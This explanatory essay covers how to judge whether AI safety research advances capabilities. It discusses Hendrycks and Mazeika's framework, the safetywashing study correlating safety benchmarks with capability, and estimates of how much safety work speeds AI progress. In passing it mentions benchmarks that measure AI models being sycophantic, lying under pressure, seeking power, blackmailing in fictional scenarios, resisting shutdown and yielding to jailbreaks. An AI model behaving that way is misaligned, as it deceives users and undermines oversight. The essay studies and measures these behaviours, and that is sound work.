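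Hendrycks and Mazeika's own example sheets show how easily authors excuse themselves. In three of the five, they describe a possible contribution to capabilities and then explain why they left the relevant box empty. For outlier exposure, their reason is that anomaly detection had not yet influenced active learning much. For adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it robust, they acknowledge that related work had improved language models, but call this a one-off that was not part of the paper.

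The most concrete admission concerns Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with a moral label for each action. To run their experiments in reasonable time, its creators modified a widely used software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika say in the sheet that this change contributes to capabilities research. They left the box for general goals empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. That is a reasonable argument about counterfactual acceleration, but the item is about whether the work helps with efficiency, which it did. Nearly any project could pass if authors were allowed to discount whatever they think would have happened anyway.

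These excuses may be sincere. People who have chosen a project usually believe in it, and they know its intended use better than the uses others might find. A sensible remedy is to have a capabilities researcher from outside the team write the red-teaming answer, since they are more likely to see what they could do with the result. Teams can also phrase their answers so that an experiment could prove them wrong. For example, a prediction that accuracy on four named tests will change by less than one point is easier to check than a claim that the project will not improve general capabilities.

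### Measuring safety and capability together

To check such a prediction, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both its safety metric and some correlates of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari game scores. They plot general capabilities on one axis and the safety metric on the other. In their chart, moving from Model A to Model B improves only safety, while moving to Model C improves both. Readers can't tell which of these happened if a paper reports only safety scores.

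Their real example is a chart that plots image classifiers' ImageNet accuracy against their anomaly detection, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve shows what share of the unfamiliar photographs a detector catches at each rate of false alarms. The area under it equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar photograph a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two unfamiliar photographs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The detector orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 75 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

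Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better. But if we extend the trend to perfect ImageNet accuracy, the AUROC reaches only about 88 per cent, so given one normal and one anomalous image, the detector would still rank them in the wrong order about one time in eight. Hendrycks concludes that improving accuracy will not come close to solving anomaly detection. To get further, researchers have to improve detection at a given level of accuracy.

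This is good evidence that the two abilities are distinct, but the figure of 88 per cent is somewhat uncertain because it comes from extending a line beyond the models used to fit it. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a model's understanding of images could keep improving after that, which might improve anomaly detection. Not every capability method follows the trend. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before its main task, has improved several measures of robustness and monitoring, but Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of images, makes anomaly detection worse.

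An invented example shows how to use such a trend. Four ordinary models have accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and AUROCs of 69, 72, 77 and 84. The straight line that fits these points best is

AUROC = 38 + 0.5 × accuracy,

so each extra point of accuracy tends to bring half a point of AUROC. Model A is the one with 80 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 77. One team keeps this model and builds a better detector, which raises the AUROC to 83 and leaves accuracy at 80. Another team trains a larger model with 92 per cent accuracy, and its AUROC is also 83. Both teams can report a gain of six points. But the line predicts a gain of 0.5 × 12 = 6 points from the larger model's extra accuracy, so the second team has only moved along the trend. The line predicts no gain for the first team, whose six points are all differential progress.

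The result depends on the metrics used, and a badly chosen safety metric can also reward capability. Hendrycks warns against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration for this reason. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence scores 0.24. One that is right 80 per cent of the time and always claims 80 per cent scores 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated overall, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. The expected calibration error, which directly compares confidence with the share of correct answers, is zero for both.

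A percentage scale can also make large safety gains look small. Raising a system's reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures by a factor of ten. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest counting "nines" of reliability instead, defined as k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Reliability of 99 per cent is two nines, and 99.9 per cent is three. On this scale, a tenfold cut in failures adds one nine however reliable the system already is.

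In some projects, the same number measures both safety and capability. In the walking task in *The Expertise Problem*, a higher reward means both that the simulated body walks better and that the agent has learned more accurately what its teachers want. Researchers could separate the two by training a second agent directly on the true reward, without teachers. Choosing teachers better would not change the second agent's performance, but it would bring the performance of the agent that learns from feedback closer to it. The researchers could then describe the gain as better learning of intentions, although a customer would notice only that the product had improved.

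Test scores also miss some externalities. The faster text-generation code from the Jiminy Cricket project would not appear in any comparison of the trained agents, because it made the model faster to run without changing how well it performed. Answering the written questions did reveal it. Results in one domain also may not hold in another. Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of image classifiers but has improved some language models, so a team that tested only image classifiers would have missed the externality.

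### Why a literal ratio fails

Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", though they add "so to speak". It is tempting to take the phrase literally and divide the change in safety by the change in capability. With the numbers from the invented example and a few more, this produces strange results:

| Method | Change in safety | Change in capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
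| Larger model | +6 | +12 | 0.5 |
| Better detector, same model | +6 | 0 | undefined |
| Detector that raises accuracy slightly | +6 | +0.1 | 60 |
| Detector that lowers accuracy slightly | +6 | −0.1 | −60 |
| More robust, less accurate model | +20 | −10 | −2 |
| Less robust, more accurate model | −20 | +10 | −2 |

The criterion favours work like the better detector, but the ratio is undefined when the effect on accuracy is zero. When the measured effect is tiny, the ratio becomes enormous and its sign depends on chance. With 10,000 test photographs and an accuracy near 80 per cent, the standard error of the accuracy score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 of a percentage point. A difference of 0.1 of a point between two models could easily be noise, yet it moves the ratio from 60 to −60.

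Negative changes cause a worse problem, because a method that trades accuracy for robustness gets the same ratio as one that does the reverse. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika report in their sheet for adversarial training that it reduces ordinary accuracy and considerably increases the cost of training. They still count it as improving the balance, which is sensible, but the ratio of −2 does not show that improvement.

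Dividing the safety score by the capability score, instead of dividing the changes in them, always gives a number, but researchers can raise that number by damaging the model. In the invented example, Model A has an AUROC of 77 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, so its ratio is about 0.96. If its AUROC fell to 60 and its accuracy to 40 per cent, the ratio would rise to 1.5, although the model would be worse at both tasks.

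Papers can avoid these problems by reporting the two changes separately, each with its margin of error, and comparing the safety gain with what the trend predicts. A large loss of capability should then show up as a drawback. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked "Competitive Pressures" for adversarial training, and they observe that most deployed image classifiers don't use it because it lowers accuracy, lengthens training and is inconvenient.

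## Checking whether a safety benchmark measures general capability

A trend line can show how far one safety metric, such as anomaly detection, rises with general capability. Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to dozens of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to compare models. They asked whether the models that do well on a safety benchmark are the same models that do well on everything else. If so, a company can raise its safety score by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

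Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. Adam Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, had recommended the word for any work that people misleadingly present as helping with safety, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. A commenter on *beware safety washing*, an online post, objects that the analogy is weak because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Ren and colleagues' narrower meaning partly avoids this objection, because researchers can measure whether a safety score correlates with capability without agreeing on what safety requires.

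Ren and colleagues see three causes. People tend to count research as safety research if a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. Companies want to look responsible, and applicants for safety grants have a reason to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work.

### From twelve benchmarks to one score

The study covers 26 chat models and 27 base models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, and anyone can download them. The method has four steps:

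1. Run every model on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover things like academic knowledge, school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. The results form a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Normalise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.
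3. Find the 12 weights, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of a model's normalised scores vary as much as possible from model to model. These weights are the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's weighted sum, (B · PC₁)ᵢ, is its capabilities score.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between these results and the capabilities scores. This is the capabilities correlation.

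The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. If there are n models without ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues report it as a percentage, so 78.7 per cent means 0.787.

The first principal component accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variance in capability results for chat models and 78.3 per cent for base models. A single number therefore holds most of the information about which models are stronger. In an online discussion, a reader asked why the paper used this component instead of simply averaging the benchmarks. A co-author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, and suspected that an average would give very similar results.

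The capabilities score depends on which 12 benchmarks the researchers chose, so they also calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no published estimate existed, they estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are fragments of text. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute and the capabilities score had a correlation of 96.5 per cent, so the score mostly tracks training compute.

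### An example with five models

Here are invented results for five models on three capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 15 | −2.05 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 5 | −1.63 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 35 | 1.63 | 55 | 55 |
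| E | 70 | 50 | 45 | 2.05 | 60 | 45 |

Each capability column has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. Model E scores 20 points above the mean on knowledge, 10 above on reasoning and 20 above on maths, so its normalised scores are 1.414, 0.707 and 1.414. The first principal component has weights of 0.592, 0.570 and 0.570, and E's capabilities score is

0.592 × 1.414 + 0.570 × 0.707 + 0.570 × 1.414 = 2.05.

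The weights are nearly equal because the three benchmarks agree closely, which is also why an average would have given the same order.

On the truthfulness quiz, the models rank in the same order as on capabilities, except that A and B are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreak resistance, models A to E rank 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, counting from the lowest score. The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A developer could expect a stronger model to score higher on the quiz, but not on jailbreak resistance.

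A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. If the quiz scores ran from 60.1 to 60.5 in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the gain of 0.4 points would be too small to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much a safety score rises for each unit of capability. They consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when the correlation and the slope are both high.

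### Results by area

To judge what counts as high, Ren and colleagues offer some comparisons. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another across the chat models. The researchers treat anything below 40 per cent as low. By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely follow capability. The main results, in per cent, are:

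| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 70.3 | 82.2 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 69.7 | 81.2 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 90.5 | 88.8 |
| Misleading language questions | ANLI | 74.5 | 81.5 |
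| Resisting flattery of the user | Sycophancy | −65.6 | −66.8 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −79.2 | −31.4 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −90.6 | −88.6 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations that a language model grades on criteria based on human preferences. Its results correlate with the capabilities score more strongly than those of MATH, a mathematics benchmark that is one of the 12 components of that score. The correlation for MATH is only 61.5 per cent. Many companies would call a high MT-Bench result a sign of alignment, but it partly reflects intelligence because people prefer intelligent assistants.

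The results for machine ethics differ sharply. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, and stronger models did this better. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer its user seems to prefer, and stronger models did this more often. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tracks harm and power-seeking in text adventure games, also correlate negatively with capability (−49.9 per cent). Ren and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because what a model knows about ethics is distinct from how it tends to act, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measurements.

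GPQA and QuALITY appear on the list because researchers use them in work on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Both correlate with general capability as strongly as ordinary capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of this work repackages capability research, and note that it increasingly focuses on mathematics performance. The correlation alone supports a weaker conclusion, because an oversight experiment might test whether a person with an AI assistant can catch a wrong answer to a GPQA question, which the model's own accuracy on GPQA does not measure.

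How closely an adversarial robustness benchmark correlates with general capability depends on the kind of attack. AdvGLUE adds typing errors, paraphrases and other distortions to GLUE, a set of ordinary language tests. Its correlation with capability is 65.5 per cent, against 61.7 per cent for undistorted GLUE, so the distortions did nothing to separate it from capability. By contrast, three jailbreak tests have correlations between −28.4 and −42.8 per cent for chat models. Image models show the same split. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, has a correlation of 97.9 per cent with ordinary accuracy, whereas the correlation is −41.8 per cent for resistance to changes that an algorithm computes to fool the model.

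WMDP has a negative correlation with capability because of how it is scored. It is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help somebody build weapons, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer questions correctly. If it were scored as a normal exam, the correlation for chat models would be +88.6 per cent, so WMDP correlates with capability at least as strongly as ETHICS does. It is hard to use for safetywashing because a stronger model gets a worse score, but a developer could improve the score by making the model worse at everything.

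Small changes to a benchmark can change how strongly its scores correlate with general capability. When TruthfulQA requires a short written answer and another model judges whether it is true, the correlation for chat models falls from 81.2 to 32.8 per cent. A model can do well on that version by declining to comment. If the answer must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9 per cent.

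Correlations near 80 or 90 per cent are much more reliable than any sorting of benchmarks near the 40 per cent threshold. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0 to 70 per cent, even if we treat the models as independent. Eight of them belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, so they are not independent.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

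Hendrycks's warning about the Brier score has a precise mathematical basis. In a simplified form that considers only the answer a model chooses, let c be the model's stated confidence and p(c) the share of answers it gets right when it states that confidence. The score then splits into two terms:

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))],

where E is the average over all the model's answers. The first term is the squared calibration error, and it is zero when the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. The second, which statisticians call refinement, shrinks as the model's answers become reliably right, whether or not it states the right confidence.

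The calibrated model from the earlier example is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence, so its Brier score of 0.24 comes entirely from the refinement term. An overconfident model might be right 80 per cent of the time but always report 95 per cent confidence. Its calibration term would be 0.15² = 0.0225 and its refinement term 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.1825. The overconfident model therefore gets the better (lower) Brier score despite its poor calibration. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term, ranks the two models correctly on calibration, at 0 for the calibrated model and 0.15 for the overconfident one.

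The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between chat models' accuracy and their Brier scores, but only 20.1 per cent between accuracy and the RMS calibration error. For image models the figures were 98.5 and 15.2 per cent. On some other datasets the RMS error was more closely correlated with accuracy. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the correlation was 47.9 per cent, though it fell to −7.0 per cent after the researchers adjusted the overall level of each model's confidence. Still, using the RMS error instead of the Brier score removes most of the link with accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be suitable for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, whose accuracy stays the same.

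### What benchmark designers and researchers should do

Ren and colleagues make three recommendations. Anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. Designers should look for safety properties that are not correlated with capability, and build benchmarks around them. Developers should claim progress on safety only when they have made differential progress, and should not use benchmarks that are highly correlated with capability as evidence for it.

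One alternative is to keep the correlated benchmarks and agree to compare methods only on the same model. The researchers doubt that such norms last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on image corruption, for example, proposed metrics that controlled for general performance, but later studies drifted away from them. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one version in which the passage lacks the information needed to answer the question and another in which the passage contains it. The second version has a correlation of 76.8 per cent with capability. BBQ's creators included it as an ordinary comprehension test for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric.

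Some of the same researchers applied their advice to honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. By their definition, the model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3 per cent with accurate beliefs and −59.9 per cent with honesty. The benchmark therefore separates accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA mixes. However, the scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty as compute increases, because a model with no consistent belief on a question cannot lie about it, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

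The recommendation about which problems to choose is based on the bitter lesson, the argument that researchers should not work on problems that larger models will fix. The correlations are meant to identify those problems. Based on the 2024 figures, a researcher would work on sycophancy, jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge, and leave misconceptions to the companies that train larger models.

Ren and colleagues also want safety researchers to judge a new technique partly by how far it makes safety improve with scale. A successful technique would turn a low correlation between safety and general capability into a high one. A high correlation therefore makes a benchmark worse evidence of progress in safety research, but it is good news about the underlying problem if the benchmark measures that problem well.

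### The effect of safety training on the correlations

Companies have probably increased safety training as their models have become more capable. Safety scores could therefore rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing to them.

In the five-model example, suppose E's developer trains it to resist jailbreaks, which raises its score on that test from 45 to 80. The ranks of models A to E become 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5, and the squared differences add up to 10. The correlation goes from −0.3 to +0.5, even though the questions and the other four models haven't changed. Someone could also get the correlation they wanted by choosing which models to include.

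A reader raised this objection online, and one of the co-authors largely accepted it. The co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal, that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and that they may not hold for models with new safety training. But the co-author considered them a practical starting point for finding out which safety issues will persist with scale, and added that the method makes most sense for models that share the same training techniques, or even belong to the same family. The paper recommends rechecking the correlations as training techniques change.

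Base models allow a partial test of whether safety training explains these correlations, since developers have not yet trained them to refuse harmful requests. Their correlations with capability on MT-Bench, ETHICS, TruthfulQA, GPQA and QuALITY range from 64 to 90 per cent, so safety training cannot be the main reason. For jailbreaks, the correlation is −79.2 per cent for base models but −31.4 per cent for chat models. A stronger base model presumably carries out a harmful request more competently, and chat training weakens that relationship by teaching models to refuse. The weaker correlation for chat models therefore reflects the training methods of 2024 as well as the nature of jailbreaks.

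Newer studies also suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal for safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge scores with two safety outcomes, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and resisting jailbreaks, in up to 41 models from 12 developers. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged −0.14 and +0.26, respectively. Models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. The study included only a few models from each developer, so these averages are rough.

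Concordia AI, a company that tracks models from 15 developers, found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. It reported this in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which accompanied its report for the third quarter of 2025. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a similar pattern in a risk index that includes MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a test of miscalibration. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the center's capability rankings but ninth on safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind it in capability and ranked first on safety.

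### Correlations that change as models grow

Anyone who uses a benchmark's correlation with general capability to choose research problems is predicting that the correlation will hold for later models. TruthfulQA shows how that prediction can fail. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but later, still larger models did better. A researcher who had calculated the correlation early would have concluded that scaling makes misconceptions worse.

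When presenting the safetywashing study online, its authors said it was reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy. The evidence since then is mixed. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small open models that score images of fantasy characters, and found that sycophancy fell steeply as the models got larger (a correlation of −0.96). But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that more capable models were better at resisting pressure to change a correct answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in 18 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.1. The second study suggests that GPT-4.1 may have looked resistant because it already agreed with users so often that it had little room to agree more. The two studies test different behaviour in different kinds of model, so they don't settle whether the prediction is right.

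Even a stable upward trend may be too slow. If the rate of a dangerous failure falls from 10 to 9 per cent while compute grows a thousandfold, the correlation can be 100 per cent, but scaling still can't be relied on to solve the problem. The slope matters more here, as do the level of safety people need and when they need it. The study reports slopes for some benchmarks but doesn't estimate when any will reach an acceptable level.

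### What a high correlation does not establish

A high capabilities correlation means that more capable models tend to get better safety scores, but raising a model's safety score does not necessarily make it more capable. For example, training a model on moral judgements could improve its performance on ETHICS without changing its performance in mathematics. To find out whether a technique advances capability, researchers have to apply it to a model and measure the model's safety and capability scores before and after.

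The correlation therefore supports the redundancy argument but provides little evidence about the harm argument. Ren and colleagues connect the two arguments through incentives. They argue that if a correlated benchmark becomes popular, people will be under pressure to improve their scores in the easiest way, by building more capable models. This is plausible for a company that wants good publicity, but less so for a small academic team that cannot afford to train a larger model.

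A high correlation may mean that the safety problem shrinks as models improve, or that the benchmark misses the part of the problem that will remain. MT-Bench, for example, tests whether people like a model's answers, not whether a very capable system would resist being shut down. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if important alignment failures persist in stronger models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. Their results are therefore a strong argument against citing MT-Bench as evidence of safety, but a much weaker argument against alignment research.

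They go further and call alignment theory, by which they mean using abstract arguments to guide deep learning research, counterproductive. They list verbal arguments for and against work in each area and observe that equally persuasive arguments accompany very different correlations with general capability. Robustness is a good example, because the correlations for ANLI and jailbreaks differ so much. But they did not ask anyone to predict the correlations in advance, so they cannot say how inaccurate informed judgement would have been. Their own tentative distinction between knowledge and behaviour did fairly well when MASK later used it.

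### Low correlation and the quality of a benchmark

A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not validate a benchmark, but following their recommendation to look for low correlations could still favour noisy benchmarks. If only a quarter of the variance in a test's scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 80 per cent will appear as 80 × √0.25 = 40 per cent. A poor test of capability could therefore come close to looking like a test of safety that is independent of capability. Designers can guard against this by running the test twice and checking that the models rank in a similar order.

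A correlation can also mislead when it is based on few models. Wang and colleagues compared two safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The correlation between scores on the two tests was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

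In R-Judge, one of those tests, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The test's correlation with MMLU depends heavily on the metric. It is +0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but only +0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe. A designer could get a low correlation by choosing specificity, but a program that always answered "safe" would then get a perfect score. The benchmark's official metric, F1, has the opposite weakness. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

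Safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability often correlate weakly with each other too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared several of the less capability-correlated benchmarks from the safetywashing study, using the original data, and found that many had very low correlations with each other, apart from the three jailbreak tests. This could be because safety consists of many separate properties, or because some of the tests are mostly noise. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. This is good evidence against assuming that better-liked models behave more safely, but it does not show whether the benchmark predicts behaviour in real use.

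*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original study on newer models. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlations with capability were negative. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so the central finding of the safetywashing study still holds for models newer than those it tested.

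They also show how to investigate a suspicious benchmark. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy does not distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

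A test's format can also affect the correlations. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they were supposed to measure different things. All 12 capability benchmarks in the safetywashing study have fixed answers, so some safety benchmarks may have looked independent of capability partly because of how they were scored. Format is not the only factor, since MT-Bench uses a language model as its judge and still has a correlation of 78.7 per cent. Designers can reduce the problem by including capability tests in the same format as their safety test. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on advanced processors to collect their results, but they have published the data, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and calculate its correlations with fairly little computing.

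## Weighing safety gained against faster AI progress

Teams often find that a method improves both safety and general capabilities. The stricter version of the criterion rules out such a method, while the weaker version can accept it even if it brings powerful AI much closer. To choose sensibly between such projects, a researcher needs some idea of how much safety progress would make up for a given amount of faster AI progress.

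### Subtracting instead of dividing

Christiano took up this problem in his exchange with Hendrycks. He compared a project that produces one unit of safety and no capability with one that produces ten units of safety and one of capability, where every unit takes about the same labour to discover. A rule based on the ratio of safety to capability would favour the first project, but Christiano preferred the second. He suggested scoring a project as

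value = safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines,

where X is the amount of safety progress that would just make up for one unit of acceleration. The two projects score 1 and 10 − X, so Christiano's preference is right if X is below 9.

The table adds an invented third project, with more of both, and gives each project's score at four values of X:

| Project | Safety | Acceleration | X = 1 | X = 3 | X = 5 | X = 12 |
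|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Ambitious | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | −4 | −32 |

The ambitious project ranks first when X is below 2, the mixed one when X is between 2 and 9, and the cautious one when X is above 9, although the cautious project achieves very little. A project with a negative score does more harm than good, so a team should drop it even if they have nothing better to work on. The ambitious project's score turns negative when X passes 4, and the mixed project's when X passes 10.

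The stricter version of the criterion sets X enormously high, and ignoring externalities sets it to zero. Christiano did not give a value. He said that the question should be quantitative, and that he had not seen a reasonable rough calculation from the safety community that supported its emphasis on externalities. He thought people were applying a moral rule against advancing capabilities in a case where most of the good arguments for such rules don't apply.

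### How much safety research speeds up AI

Christiano estimates that a 10 per cent increase in the number of people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, because the field is crowded and progress also depends on computing power. He expects a smaller effect from safety researchers, since they are not trying to speed up progress. If they made up 10 per cent of the field and ignored externalities, he thinks they would accelerate overall progress by less than 1 per cent, or less than four days over a year.

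He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. His 3 per cent fits a more recent calculation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI assistance has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, Cotra concludes that researchers would need to work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast at first, and perhaps 10 times as fast later, as the easier discoveries run out. If ten times the labour doubles the pace, the pace is proportional to labour to the power of 0.3, so 10 per cent more labour makes progress 1.1^0.3 ≈ 1.03 times as fast. If four times the labour is enough, the increase is about 5 per cent. Hiring would probably achieve less, since Cotra's figures describe people who do everything faster,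 and ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. Both estimates depend on assumptions about diminishing returns, so their agreement is only mild support for his figure.

Evidence about individual projects is mostly anecdotal. *Project Proposal*, an online post that mentions the language model GPT-2 as a current concern, reports a common view that somebody else will probably do the same work within six months. Its author had avoided some ambitious capabilities projects, and each time another researcher soon carried out the idea. The author still suspected that safety researchers accepted this view partly because they wanted to continue their work, and proposed that one to four people study the question systematically for up to two years.

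### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Even a small acceleration could be a bad bargain if the research behind it did little for safety. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, an online post that urges safety researchers not to advance capabilities, compared the two effects using three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers.
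- B is how much safety researchers accelerate capabilities, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is how many months of safety progress it would take to make up for bringing powerful AI one month closer.

Multiplying them gives the harm from externalities as a share of the value of the safety work. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and each field speeds up in proportion to its staff. Ten extra safety researchers then speed up safety research by 10 per cent, which adds 1.2 months of progress in a year. If they worked on capabilities instead, they would speed up AI by 1 per cent. With B at 10 per cent, their safety work speeds up AI by 0.1 per cent, or 0.012 months in a year. If C is 10, this speedup does as much harm as losing 0.12 months of safety progress, a tenth of what they contributed.

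C is greater than 1 because when powerful AI arrives a month early, governments, companies and the public lose a month of preparation, as safety researchers do. The commenter thought 10 was a reasonably conservative guess for C, said the true figure used to be much lower, and expected it to rise as more of the world began to respond to AI.

| Assumptions | A | B | C | Harm as a share of benefit |
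|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few safety researchers, little spillover | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| More safety researchers | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Safety work accelerates AI as much as direct work | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Safety work accelerates AI ten times as much | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| Little spillover, but time is very valuable | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

The commenter used the first two sets of assumptions, then argued that the true figure was nearer 1 per cent than 10. One reason is that better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce also bring powerful AI closer. The commenter put the share due to capabilities research below 30 per cent.

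The main disagreement is about B. The commenter's impression was that many people in the safety community would put it at around 100 per cent, and at around 1,000 per cent for good alignment work. These values would change the conclusion, because the harm cancels the entire benefit in the third row and is ten times the benefit in the fourth. Even with A at 1 per cent, a B of 1,000 per cent would cancel the benefit.

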